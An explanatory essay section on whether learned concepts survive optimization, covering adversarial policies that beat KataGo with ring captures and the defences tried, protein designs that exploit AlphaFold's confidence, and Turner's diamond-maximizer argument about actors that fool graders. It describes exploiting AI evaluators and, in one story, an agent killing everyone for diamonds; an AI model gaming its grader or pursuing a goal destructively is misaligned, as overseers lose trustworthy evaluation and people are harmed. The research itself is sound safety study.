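In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by occupying all of them. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent its capture, and dead if nothing can save it. So "alive" has an exact definition, unlike "smile" or "good answer". But nobody can work through every sequence of moves on a full-size board, so players and programs have to judge most groups by experience.

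### How KataGo combines judgment with search

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network that mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses these predictions as a map with values from −1 to +1. KataGo doesn't use the map to choose moves, but the map shows that the network judges ownership as a matter of degree. By 2022 KataGo had learned from about 57 million games, mostly against itself.

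During a game, KataGo looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, adds one new position at the end and evaluates it with the network. Each repetition is a *visit*. At its own turns in a line, it follows the move *c* with the highest value of

*V*(*c*) + *α* · *P*(*c*) · √(*N* − 1) / (1 + *n*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average evaluation of the positions explored after move *c*, and *P*(*c*) is the probability the network gives to *c*. *N* is the number of positions explored so far from this point, *n*(*c*) is the number explored after *c*, and *α* sets how readily the search tries moves it has explored little. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side. KataGo then usually plays the move it has explored most.

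The network both evaluates positions and influences which ones the search explores. Suppose *α* is 1 and the network gives a probability of 0.1% to the only move that saves a group. If the search hasn't tried that move yet, the second term is about 0.06 after 4,096 visits and about 3 after 10 million, so a long search will eventually try it. But until the search follows the line far enough to reach the capture, it relies on the network's evaluations, including any mistakes.

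### An opponent trained against a fixed copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The attacker started with random weights and played weak, early versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

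The first attack took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network could judge these positions.

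The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing and trained another attacker, which found a different weakness. This one took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. It also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

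The researchers estimate that KataGo is already better than any human at a few hundred visits per move. Ten million visits take over an hour on a high-end home computer. Yet the attacker ranked among novices on a public Go server and lost to a novice on the research team.

### The ring

The attacker won by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. It placed a small group that looked dead and let KataGo surround it with a chain that looped back on itself, then gradually surrounded that chain from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones many times with moves a human beginner might find, but it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

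The loop itself seems to cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues changed a few stones, in one case just one, to break a loop without changing which groups were safe or how many liberties they had. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that as information about liberties passes around the loop, the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and so overrates the group's safety. The network makes this error even though an ordinary algorithm already supplies it with liberty counts.

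Such rings are rare in normal play, so few appeared in KataGo's training games. When KataGo plays itself, both sides also use the same network, so neither is likely to attack a ring that the network rates as safe.

People could learn the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, as an amateur. He studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people used the trick to beat several other leading programs. With no further training, the attacker itself beat two of these programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. This weakness is simple enough for a person to understand and reuse, whereas most adversarial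 images rely on pixel changes that people can hardly see.

### Whether more search repairs the judgment

More search helps. The researchers took ten lost games and found KataGo's last chance to win in each. With 1,600 visits, it had chosen a losing move every time. With 5,000 visits it chose a correct move in two of the ten positions, with 50,000 in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

However, those games came from an attacker that had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. After more training, against up to 131,072 visits, it set traps further ahead. In samples of 25 games, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture when it used little search and 8.4 when it used a lot. If a search has to consider three moves at every turn, looking two moves further multiplies the number of lines by nine. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits for each of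 five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. It still chose a losing move in all five.

Search therefore compensates for the faulty evaluation when the capture is close enough to find, but it doesn't change the network. KataGo's training does feed search results back into the network, but only from positions that come up in its training games, so the network's evaluation of rings can be corrected only if those games include rings.

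### Three defences

KataGo's developers tried that. In December 2022 they began a form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 400 games against the updated KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

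In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation, relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
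| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Small group inside a ring | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many capturable stones nearby | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in the centre | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

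In the gift attack, which did not use a ring, KataGo gave away two stones when it needed to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade the recapture. The network's input marks such forbidden moves, so the network had the information it needed. In February 2024 the developers added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training. The ring attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's from 91% to zero. A new attacker then succeeded with a larger ring.

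For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers most of the time, but it lost to the ninth, which it had not yet trained against. Another attacker, trained separately, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks harder. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many KataGo could practise on.

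The attackers in all nine rounds used rings of different sizes with different groups inside. A person who understands one of these attacks can defend against them all, but KataGo's networks did not generalize well from one variation to the next. In the report's terms, they learned to recognize many dangerous rings without learning the general concept. This is perhaps the clearest evidence here for the exploited-boundary view, because the networks had trained on many examples with correct results.

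The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If local processing had caused the mistake, the transformer might have avoided it. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play until it could beat professionals, winning two of three games. The original attacker, which had never played it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and further training raised the attacker's win rate to 78% at 65,536 visits. The attack took substantial compute relative to the defender's training, because the transformer had received much less training than KataGo. Still, the result suggests that the cause lies in self-play, or in deep learning more generally, rather than in one kind of network.

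As the transformer trained and became stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original attacker, and so did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. Similarly, Wang and colleagues noticed that at one stage of training, their attacker was getting better at beating strong versions of KataGo but worse at beating an early, weak one. The weak version often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. A stronger player has less reason to waste moves this way, so it can lose this accidental protection.

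*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result, in which a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers reduced the average probability of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. The paper leaves other attack strategies to future work, though, and experience with KataGo suggests that a new attacker might do better. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites the attacks as evidence of imperfections in such programs. Tseng and colleagues tested no KataGo network released after May 2024, and the developers had already begun releasing larger networks by then, so the exact win rates may not apply to current versions.

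### An opponent's search and the program's own

These experiments measure how well a learned judgment withstands an opponent trained to defeat it. It is a different test when a program pursues its own judgment of which positions are safe. KataGo does this in every game, since its search looks for moves that its network evaluates highly, and the results are usually excellent. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before them. An agent that had learned about such a flaw might also avoid the positions that trigger it.

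Go programs therefore give the sensible-generalization view considerable support. KataGo's judgment extends far beyond the positions it has seen, and stronger search normally makes it play better. In Slashdot's *New Go-Playing Trick Defeats World-Class Go AI, But Loses To Human Amateurs*, Adam Gleave said that KataGo copes well with many unfamiliar strategies, although it gets weaker further from its training games. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found human players had improved by learning from the creative moves of Go programs, so strong optimization had produced moves that people judged worth copying.

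Proponents of the exploited-boundary view can argue that neither superhuman skill nor extensive search guarantees a sound concept in unusual cases. Go should have been a favourable setting for learning one, because the program trains against an opponent, the rules settle every result, and an attacker can only make legal moves. The attacks failed on the smallest boards, where KataGo's play is close to perfect, but few practical problems are small enough for a program to handle that well.

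KataGo also placed every stone of its losing rings itself, because its evaluation favoured those moves. It had no tendency to avoid positions it misjudged, and normally stayed clear of them only because they seldom arose. How well such rarity protects another system depends on whether anything pushes that system towards its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, an essay from 2023, warns that many plans for aligning a powerful AI rely on helper models that may be exploitable. Training the powerful system to score well with such a helper can push it towards the helper's mistakes even if nobody intends an attack, as happened with the reward models.

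## Protein design: optimizing a network's idea of a folded protein

Protein designers deliberately search for designs that a learned model scores highly, as developers do with reward models, but the protein designers can settle in a laboratory whether the search found something good. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds, and its sequence largely determines the shape it folds into. A random chain almost never folds into a definite shape. To test a design, researchers order a gene for it, let bacteria make the protein, and check whether it dissolves, whether its molecules are the expected size, and sometimes where the atoms are.

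### Searching for a confident prediction

Structure-prediction networks learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures. One of them, trRosetta, takes a sequence and gives probabilities for the distance and relative orientation of every pair of amino acids. According to *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies*, trRosetta learned from 15,051 protein chains. All of them had measured structures, so training did not require the network to recognize sequences that fail to fold. On the exploited-boundary view, a search should therefore find nonsense sequences that get confident predictions.

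In *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) ran such a search. They started with random chains of 100 amino acids, for which trRosetta's predictions were vague, and changed them until the predictions became sharp. To measure sharpness, they trained a second network that was given a chain's length but not its sequence, and they scored each chain by the average KL divergence between the two networks' predictions. For example, the networks divide the distance between a pair of amino acids into 37 ranges. If the second network spreads its probability evenly over the ranges and trRosetta puts all of its probability on one, the pair contributes log 37, or about 3.6 nats. If both networks spread their probability evenly, the pair contributes nothing. The score rewards sharp predictions whatever shape they describe.

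The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the score when the mix of amino acids differed from the mix in the Protein Data Bank. Each search tried 40,000 single-amino-acid substitutions. It kept every substitution that raised the score, and kept one that lowered the score by Δ with probability *e*^(−Δ/*T*). The "temperature" *T* began at 0.1 and halved every 5,000 steps. The search therefore kept a substitution that lowered the score by 0.01 about 90% of the time at the start, but only about three times in a million at the end.

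This produced 2,000 designs. The researchers took 297 high-scoring ones from the most common families of shapes, inspected them by eye for faults such as internal holes, and produced 129 of them in bacteria. Of these, 27 formed single molecules or small, uniform assemblies, and an optical test showed that all 27 had the expected kinds of local structure. Twenty-one stayed folded above 70 °C.

The team determined the full structures of three designs and compared each with its prediction by the root-mean-square distance between corresponding atoms, in ångströms (Å). For scale, a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. One design differed from its prediction by about 1.8 Å and another by 2.5 Å. The third differed by 3.7 Å, mostly because its two halves were slightly misplaced relative to each other; each half alone matched within 2.2 Å. None of the three sequences resembled that of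 any protein with a known structure.

The 21% success rate is much higher than a search over raw pixels would achieve against an ordinary image classifier, which typically produces static instead of recognizable images. This may be partly because a protein sequence gives the search fewer ways to exploit the network's errors. The researchers used 19 of the 20 standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 holds about 425 bits of information, compared with 24,576 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and a search can't make thousands of invisible changes to the chain.

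The designs were also more regular than natural proteins. They had straight helices, flat sheets and short loops, and resembled the idealized proteins that experts had designed using physical principles. Anishchenko and colleagues concluded that trRosetta had extracted these ideal properties from irregular examples. The search exaggerated what natural proteins have in common and the exaggerated versions folded, which is close to what the sensible-generalization view predicts.

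Many designs failed because patches of water-repelling amino acids on their surfaces made them stick together. In nature, such patches often mark where one protein attaches to another, and the archive contains many proteins that work in groups. Anishchenko and colleagues think trRosetta learned these patches as a normal part of a protein's surface. When they replaced the patches on some of the faulty designs with amino acids that mix well with water, several no longer stuck together.

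### A better predictor and worse proteins

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, is more accurate than trRosetta and estimates its own accuracy, with one score for each amino acid (pLDDT) and one for the whole structure (pTM). Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, searched for sequences that raised both scores. They wanted single proteins and rings of identical copies, so they also rewarded symmetry. Most searches settled on a structure within a few hundred steps.

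The researchers tested 150 designs that scored above 0.7 out of 1 on both measures. Almost none dissolved in useful amounts, and none of the few that partly dissolved had both the right number of copies and the right local structure. The researchers suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences, similar to images that fool classifiers.

They then kept the predicted shapes and threw away the sequences. A different network, ProteinMPNN, generated 24 to 48 new sequences for each shape, and AlphaFold2 predicted whether each would fold into that shape. The researchers tested 96 of the resulting designs.

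| | AlphaFold2's own sequences | ProteinMPNN's sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median soluble protein per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Produced in large amounts | almost none | 71 |
| Confirmed number of copies | none that also had the right local structure | at least 21 |

The redesigned proteins closely matched the intended shapes. The team tried to crystallize 19 and obtained structures for seven, which differed from the designs by a median of 0.6 Å. Electron microscopy of three large rings, the biggest with about 1,550 amino acids, showed differences of 0.8 to 2.3 Å. Most of these structures differ considerably from anything in the archive, so optimizing against AlphaFold2 had produced sound new shapes but bad sequences for them. *Hallucination of closed repeat proteins containing central pockets* used a similar combination of search and redesign, and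 its crystal structures also agreed closely with the designs.

Surprisingly, AlphaFold2, the more accurate predictor, gave worse sequences after a much shorter search. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason. For example, Anishchenko and colleagues penalized unusual mixes of amino acids and discarded faulty designs by eye, and some of the AlphaFold2 designs had to assemble into rings. But the results fit those from KataGo, where greater accuracy on ordinary cases did not make a network harder to exploit.

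### Why a second network could repair the sequences

ProteinMPNN, introduced in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022), solves the reverse problem. It was trained to predict the amino acid at each position of a natural protein from the protein's backbone, which is the chain without the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. On natural backbones it recovers 52% of the original amino acids, compared with 33% for Rosetta, an older program based on physical energies.

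ProteinMPNN receives only the backbone, which AlphaFold2 had largely right, and not the sequence the search had found to make AlphaFold2 confident. Any trick that depends on a particular combination of amino acids is therefore lost. A flaw in the backbone would survive, because ProteinMPNN would generate the most suitable sequence for a bad shape.

ProteinMPNN also samples sequences instead of searching for the highest score, so its output stays close to the sequences found in natural proteins. AlphaFold2 then evaluates only a few dozen candidates. Keeping the best of 48 moves the distribution by at most 2.9 nats, according to the formula for best-of-*n* sampling. That leaves far less opportunity to find AlphaFold2's mistakes than a guided search of several hundred steps does.

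Wicky and colleagues checked this explanation with a third network, an updated version of RoseTTAFold. It gave low-confidence structure predictions for most of the original sequences but correctly predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned ones. So the original sequences had exploited something particular to AlphaFold2. Ensembles of reward models often fail because their members learn the same mistakes from the same comparisons. These three networks learned from much the same archive, yet their mistakes differed enough to be useful, perhaps because ProteinMPNN learned a different task and the archive contains measurements instead of opinions.

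When crystallographers fit a structure to their measurements, the exact positions of the backbone atoms may retain traces of which amino acids were there. ProteinMPNN could have relied on these traces, which can help a network score well on archived structures but are absent from newly designed backbones. They resemble the predictive patterns in photographs that people don't notice. Dauparas and colleagues blurred the traces by randomly shifting the atoms during training. This lowered accuracy on archived backbones, but a version trained with shifts of about 0.3 Å generated two to three times as many sequences that AlphaFold predicted would fold accurately into the target shape.

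### BindCraft and proteins that bind

Medicine mostly needs proteins that attach to a particular target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that older methods based on physical energies generally had success rates below 1%. *AlphaFold two years on* describes one set of tests in which using AlphaFold only to filter such designs raised the rate eight- to thirtyfold.

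BindCraft, published in *Nature* in 2025, optimizes against AlphaFold2 directly. It starts with a random sequence for the binder and uses the version of AlphaFold2 for protein complexes to predict how the binder and the target fit together. It then uses gradients from the network to change the sequence so that the network's confidence in the complex rises. ProteinMPNN rewrites the binder's sequence except where the binder touches the target, because those amino acids have to fit the target closely.

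The results then have to pass filters. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* (Prihoda, Ancona and colleagues, 2026) describes software that includes BindCraft and its default filters. The single-chain version of AlphaFold2, which did not guide the search, predicts the structure again, and Rosetta checks the contact surface by physical criteria. The two versions of AlphaFold2 are closely related, so the second prediction is a weaker check than one from an unrelated network, but Rosetta's energies do not come from the same training.

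In *Behind the Paper*, BindCraft's developers recall that seven of their first nine designs for PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours escape the immune system, bound to it, and that nobody on the team believed the result at first. *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* gives the developers' success rates as 10% to 100%, depending on the target. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimeric antigen receptors*, from another laboratory, reports higher success with BindCraft than with a method based on the generator RFdiffusion for three targets on cell surfaces. In *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides*, another team used BindCraft to design short peptides and found good binders for the protein MDM2 and for a site on the protein WDR5, but none for the surface where PD-L1 meets its natural partner.

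*Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* says that methods like BindCraft have so far done better than generators at designing binders. It mentions a suspicion that this is partly because the same network guides the search and then filters the designs. Using one network for both would inflate computed scores, but it could not make a protein bind in a test tube. Generators can also do well in lab tests. *Latent-X* (2025) reports that 10% to 64% of the small binders it sampled from a generator and tested bound, depending on the target, which overlaps with BindCraft's range.

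Redesign by a second network no longer seems strictly necessary. *TorchCraft* (2026) searched with the weights of AlphaFold3, AlphaFold2's successor, and tested the resulting sequences in the laboratory unchanged. It found binders for all four targets it tried with small proteins and all four it tried with VHHs, a compact kind of antibody. ProteinMPNN still influenced the small proteins somewhat, because a penalty in the search kept their average mix of amino acids close to that of ProteinMPNN's sequences. For one target, a round of designs with this penalty produced more protein than an earlier round without it, although the two rounds were not matched.

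### When confidence is the wrong target

A search for high predicted confidence still goes wrong without such safeguards. *RosettaSearch* (2026) asked language models to propose sequences with a high pLDDT. The models repeated short motifs known to score well, added long runs of the amino acid alanine, or returned the natural protein they had been given as background. Written feedback about these faults steered them away from such answers. Anishchenko and colleagues' penalty on unusual mixes of amino acids would also have counted against long runs of alanine.

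Even a correct prediction of shape may not tell a designer whether a protein will work. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared ways of choosing variants of lanmodulin, a protein with no fixed shape over much of its length. Choosing those with the most confident structure predictions gave the fewest working proteins. A scorer trained on measurements of lanmodulin's function did better, though it had the advantage of learning from the same family. *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success* (Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin, 2026) collected 614 designed proteins that laboratories had already tested. Even on this task, which suits structural confidence best, scores from AlphaFold, ProteinMPNN and another predictor separated the successes from the failures only moderately well.

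### Physically impossible pockets

*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tests whether the predictions of newer models depend on physical forces. These models, which include AlphaFold3, predict the structure of a protein and a small molecule together. In one test, the researchers used the enzyme CDK2, which holds the negatively charged molecule ATP in a pocket. They changed all 11 amino acids that touch ATP and used four models to predict where ATP would go. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would actually stay in the pocket.

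| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in simulation | What the predictors did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| All 11 replaced by glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four kept ATP in place |
| All 11 replaced by phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water | 0% | All four still favoured the pocket, and two left ATP entirely inside it |
| Each replaced by a very dissimilar amino acid | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket, often overlapping with other atoms |

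The glycine result is weak evidence against the predictors, because the simulation also left ATP in the pocket much of the time. The predictors did fail on the other two changes. The researchers repeated all three changes with AlphaFold3 on 285 other complexes. In its confident predictions, AlphaFold3 placed the small molecule correctly in 78% of the original proteins and kept it in the same place in 42% to 52% of the altered ones.

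With these proteins, the networks ignore changes that should affect their predictions, which is the opposite of the failure that adversarial photographs expose. A search could exploit this failure too, because a designer can't tell from the predictor's output that a pocket has been ruined if its confidence stays high.

Masters and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of these predictors use related natural proteins as a guide. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives turn up in the search, so the network receives nearly the same information as before. This matters less for the designs in this section, since a protein made from a random sequence has no natural relatives to find. The predictions also reflected some physics. When the researchers gradually replaced the negative charges on ATP with positive ones, AlphaFold3 and another predictor eventually moved part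 of the molecule out of the pocket, though in the simulations it never bound there.

Other tests also suggest that these networks have learned physics unevenly. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to the training data. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3 produced no physically valid structure for 26% of the targets in CASP15, a standard prediction contest, because of faults such as overlapping atoms. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) warns that scores derived from predictors often rank failed designs highly because the designs' contact surfaces look typical but contain subtle incompatibilities.

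### Why the search paid off anyway

Part of the answer is that the same physical forces fold natural and designed proteins, so some regularities the networks learned from the archive still hold for sequences unlike anything in it. Natural proteins also leave room for improvement because, as Dauparas and colleagues point out, evolution mostly doesn't select for stability. A search that makes a protein more regular can therefore go beyond the training examples and still improve the protein. Of the 71 proteins produced in large amounts from ProteinMPNN's sequences, 54 kept their local structure up to 95 °C. By contrast, making an answer longer soon stops improving it, however strongly length and quality were correlated in the training data.

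The other networks and filters then removed many designs that scored well only by exploiting the scorer. Many of the remaining designs still failed, but the method works because designers can test a batch and discard the failures. If one design in ten binds, testing 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. At the older rate of one in a hundred, the chance is 26%. Unlike a chatbot's answers, which reach users untested, these designs can be tested before anyone relies on them, so a predictor can be very useful even if it is wrong about most of the designs it rates highly.

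The search also makes little use of laboratory measurements. It may query the network thousands of times for each design, while researchers measure a few dozen finished proteins, so it has little opportunity to exploit weaknesses in the measurement. For example, a sticky protein may seem to bind its target because it clings to almost everything, and *TorchCraft* notes that a successful binding test doesn't show that the two proteins meet where the network predicted.

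## The diamond-making agent: a concept that guides the search instead of being its target

Protein designers can test what a search finds before anyone relies on it. That is much harder with an AI whose plans affect the whole world, so many researchers have looked for a concept that would stay accurate under the search without such tests. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this was the wrong problem, because an agent could pursue something very effectively without searching for whatever its concept of that thing rates highest.

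The argument uses diamonds because they seem simple. *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, asks for a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given practically unlimited computing power. It measures diamond by the number of carbon atoms bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. This definition leaves little to argue about, unlike definitions of happiness, so if the problem is still hard, the complexity of human values can't be the only reason.

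An agent might satisfy even this definition without making what people call diamond. Engineers coat tools with a non-crystalline form of carbon in which most atoms have four carbon neighbours. Most of this coating counts as diamond under the formula, though a jeweller wouldn't call it diamond. If the coating were easier to make than diamond, an agent that maximized the formula would prefer it.

### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

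Turner criticized a common design in which one part of an AI, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the designers succeed completely in making the actor pursue high grades, its goal is high grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader into giving a high grade fully achieves that goal.

He illustrated this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. In one version, the boy wants to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, and he uses a mental model of her to predict the ratings. In the other, he wants to work hard and behave well. At first both versions act alike. Then the first boy discovers that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises the rating of any plan that involves being near the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he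 finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her return 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to do this, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

The argument doesn't apply to every use of grades. Engineers can reward an agent for reaching diamonds during training, and the agent may come to want diamonds, rewards or something else. People also rate their own plans without running into this problem. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is still trying to have fun. He would be in the first boy's position only if his sole aim were to find the plan he would rate highest.

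Turner had the same objection to an agent that compares every possible plan, even if it has no separate grader. Its options would include every plan that could deceive it, and it would have to rate all of them correctly. He thought graders for petting dogs or planting flowers would fail at this as surely as graders for human values. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence.

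### Values that steer the planning

In Turner's alternative, a value is a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who values candy may have thousands of these influences. One makes her reach for candy when she sees it, another makes her plan a trip to the shop when she is hungry, and a third makes her mouth water when she hears the word "candy". If she lost the third, she would still value candy. No single number in her brain measures candy, so there is nothing for her to maximize, and the influences don't have to respond correctly to every conceivable input.

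These influences also affect what she thinks about. An agent that can predict the results of its own thinking can consider whether spending the next hour looking for the plan that most strongly activates its concept of a diamond would get it more diamonds. It would expect a delusion and few diamonds, so it would think about better furnaces instead. Turner compared this with wanting to see friends. A person could look for whatever would most strongly convince him that he was with them, but he would expect to end up daydreaming alone.

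Turner also described how engineers might train such an agent. They start with a network that has learned about the world from large amounts of data and can imitate people, then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. The network already has a concept of a diamond, and using it is probably the simplest way to tell these situations apart, so training should strengthen that concept. Later the agent chooses between two certain diamonds and an even chance of five, and the engineers reward it for choosing the gamble, which yields 2.5 on average. In Turner's view, such an agent would steer towards typical diamonds, and nobody would need to settle how pure a diamond must be. (In his story, the agent eventually kills everyone to secure its diamond supply. He allowed this because the exercise asks only for diamonds.)

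### What the planner still selects for

In Turner's rough sketch, the agent starts with an empty plan and generates five possible changes at a time. It adopts the first change it predicts will lead to more diamonds and stops when it can't find one. This is a much weaker search than comparing every plan, but it still ranks plans with a learned concept.

Critics in an online discussion argued that any such planner will look for its concept's mistakes, even without aiming to be fooled. They meant programs that combine a network's evaluation with search, as KataGo does when it builds rings of stones that it then loses. They imagined "liemonds", fakes that the agent's concept accepts as diamonds. When the agent makes a liemond in training, people mark it as a failure, and training corrects the evaluation. But the correction may not change the planner's tendency to try odd things. In a new environment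 where other kinds of liemond are possible, the planner would still try odd things, and the evaluation would have new gaps.

One of Turner's defenders replied that this assumes the search will move toward the gaps, when it could go in many other directions. Training has rewarded the agent for methods that produced diamonds, such as studying geology, but never for looking for flaws in its own concept, so the agent has no particular reason to start.

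Made-up numbers help separate the two claims. Suppose one plan in a million leads to a liemond that the agent rates above any real diamond. A search through 10 million plans will almost certainly pick one. An agent that makes each decision through 1,000 rounds of five suggestions considers only 5,000 plans at a time, so it has a 0.5% chance of encountering a deceptive plan. But after 200 such decisions it has considered a million plans, and the chance is 63%. A gentle search therefore mostly delays the problem if the agent keeps making decisions. If the agent's foresight also steers it away from most deceptive plans, so that only one in a billion of the plans it considers is deceptive, the chance over 200 decisions falls to 0.1%.

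Turner's argument therefore depends on how well the agent can recognize deceptive plans in advance. The agent could probably recognize a plan to hypnotize itself or to consult a manipulative adviser. It would have more trouble with the glassy carbon if its concept of a diamond includes that material, because it would use the same concept to check the plan.

Another critic made this point by comparing the programmer's concept with the machine's. A programmer who gets a warehouse full of glassy carbon thinks the machine has exploited a loophole, but by its own concept the machine has found an excellent new way to make diamonds. The machine has no internal conflict because the programmer, who would object, is not part of it. After talking with this critic, Turner clarified that he had meant only agents that mainly or solely pursue the grader's output. That makes his claim narrower and easier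 to defend, but the machine still has to learn the right concept.

Turner did not think the match had to be exact. He expected that superintelligent versions of two people, one fanatical about pink diamonds and the other about white ones, would both make diamonds. Nate Soares expected larger errors. He thought the training would also teach the agent to like glittering things, stones cut in certain styles, or being near diamonds, and that the agent would pick up other goals while learning to think. When the agent reflected on this mixture and resolved its conflicts, it might settle on something that isn't diamond.

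Turner answered that these other values would exist alongside the wish for diamonds, and that an agent that mostly wanted diamonds would refuse to change itself in a way that led to fewer of them. He added that he had only promised to produce a great many diamonds, not to maximize them. His proposal therefore doesn't solve the problem Arbital posed, which is to make nearly as much diamond as physics allows. Whether a less demanding goal would be good enough for human welfare depends on what the agent would do with the rest of the world because of its other values.

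### When the agent learns new physics

Even an agent that has the right concept and no interest in fooling itself may change its picture of the world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent built by programmers who know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. The agent represents the world as a list of atoms, each with a number for its type and a record of its bonds. Carbon is type 6, and the agent counts type-6 atoms bound to four others of the same type. Then experiments reveal that atoms have nuclei made of smaller particles, and an accurate model of the world no longer contains any basic objects of type 6. This change in the basic categories the agent uses to describe the world is called an ontology shift.

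A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and would go on valuing diamonds. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and says that nobody has proposed a formula for it. An agent that could only imagine worlds made of indivisible atoms might instead explain the experiments by supposing that an enormous computer made of such atoms was simulating nuclear physics and feeding it the results. It would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world that contained the computer.

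Real agents would be more flexible, since they would probably describe the world at several levels, using wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. But according to Arbital, they would probably meet the problem long before they discover new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Turner listed a related problem among the open questions in his proposal. An AI that values being near diamonds might believe it is a robot, then learn that it runs on computers spread across a server farm. It would then have to work out what being "near" a diamond means.

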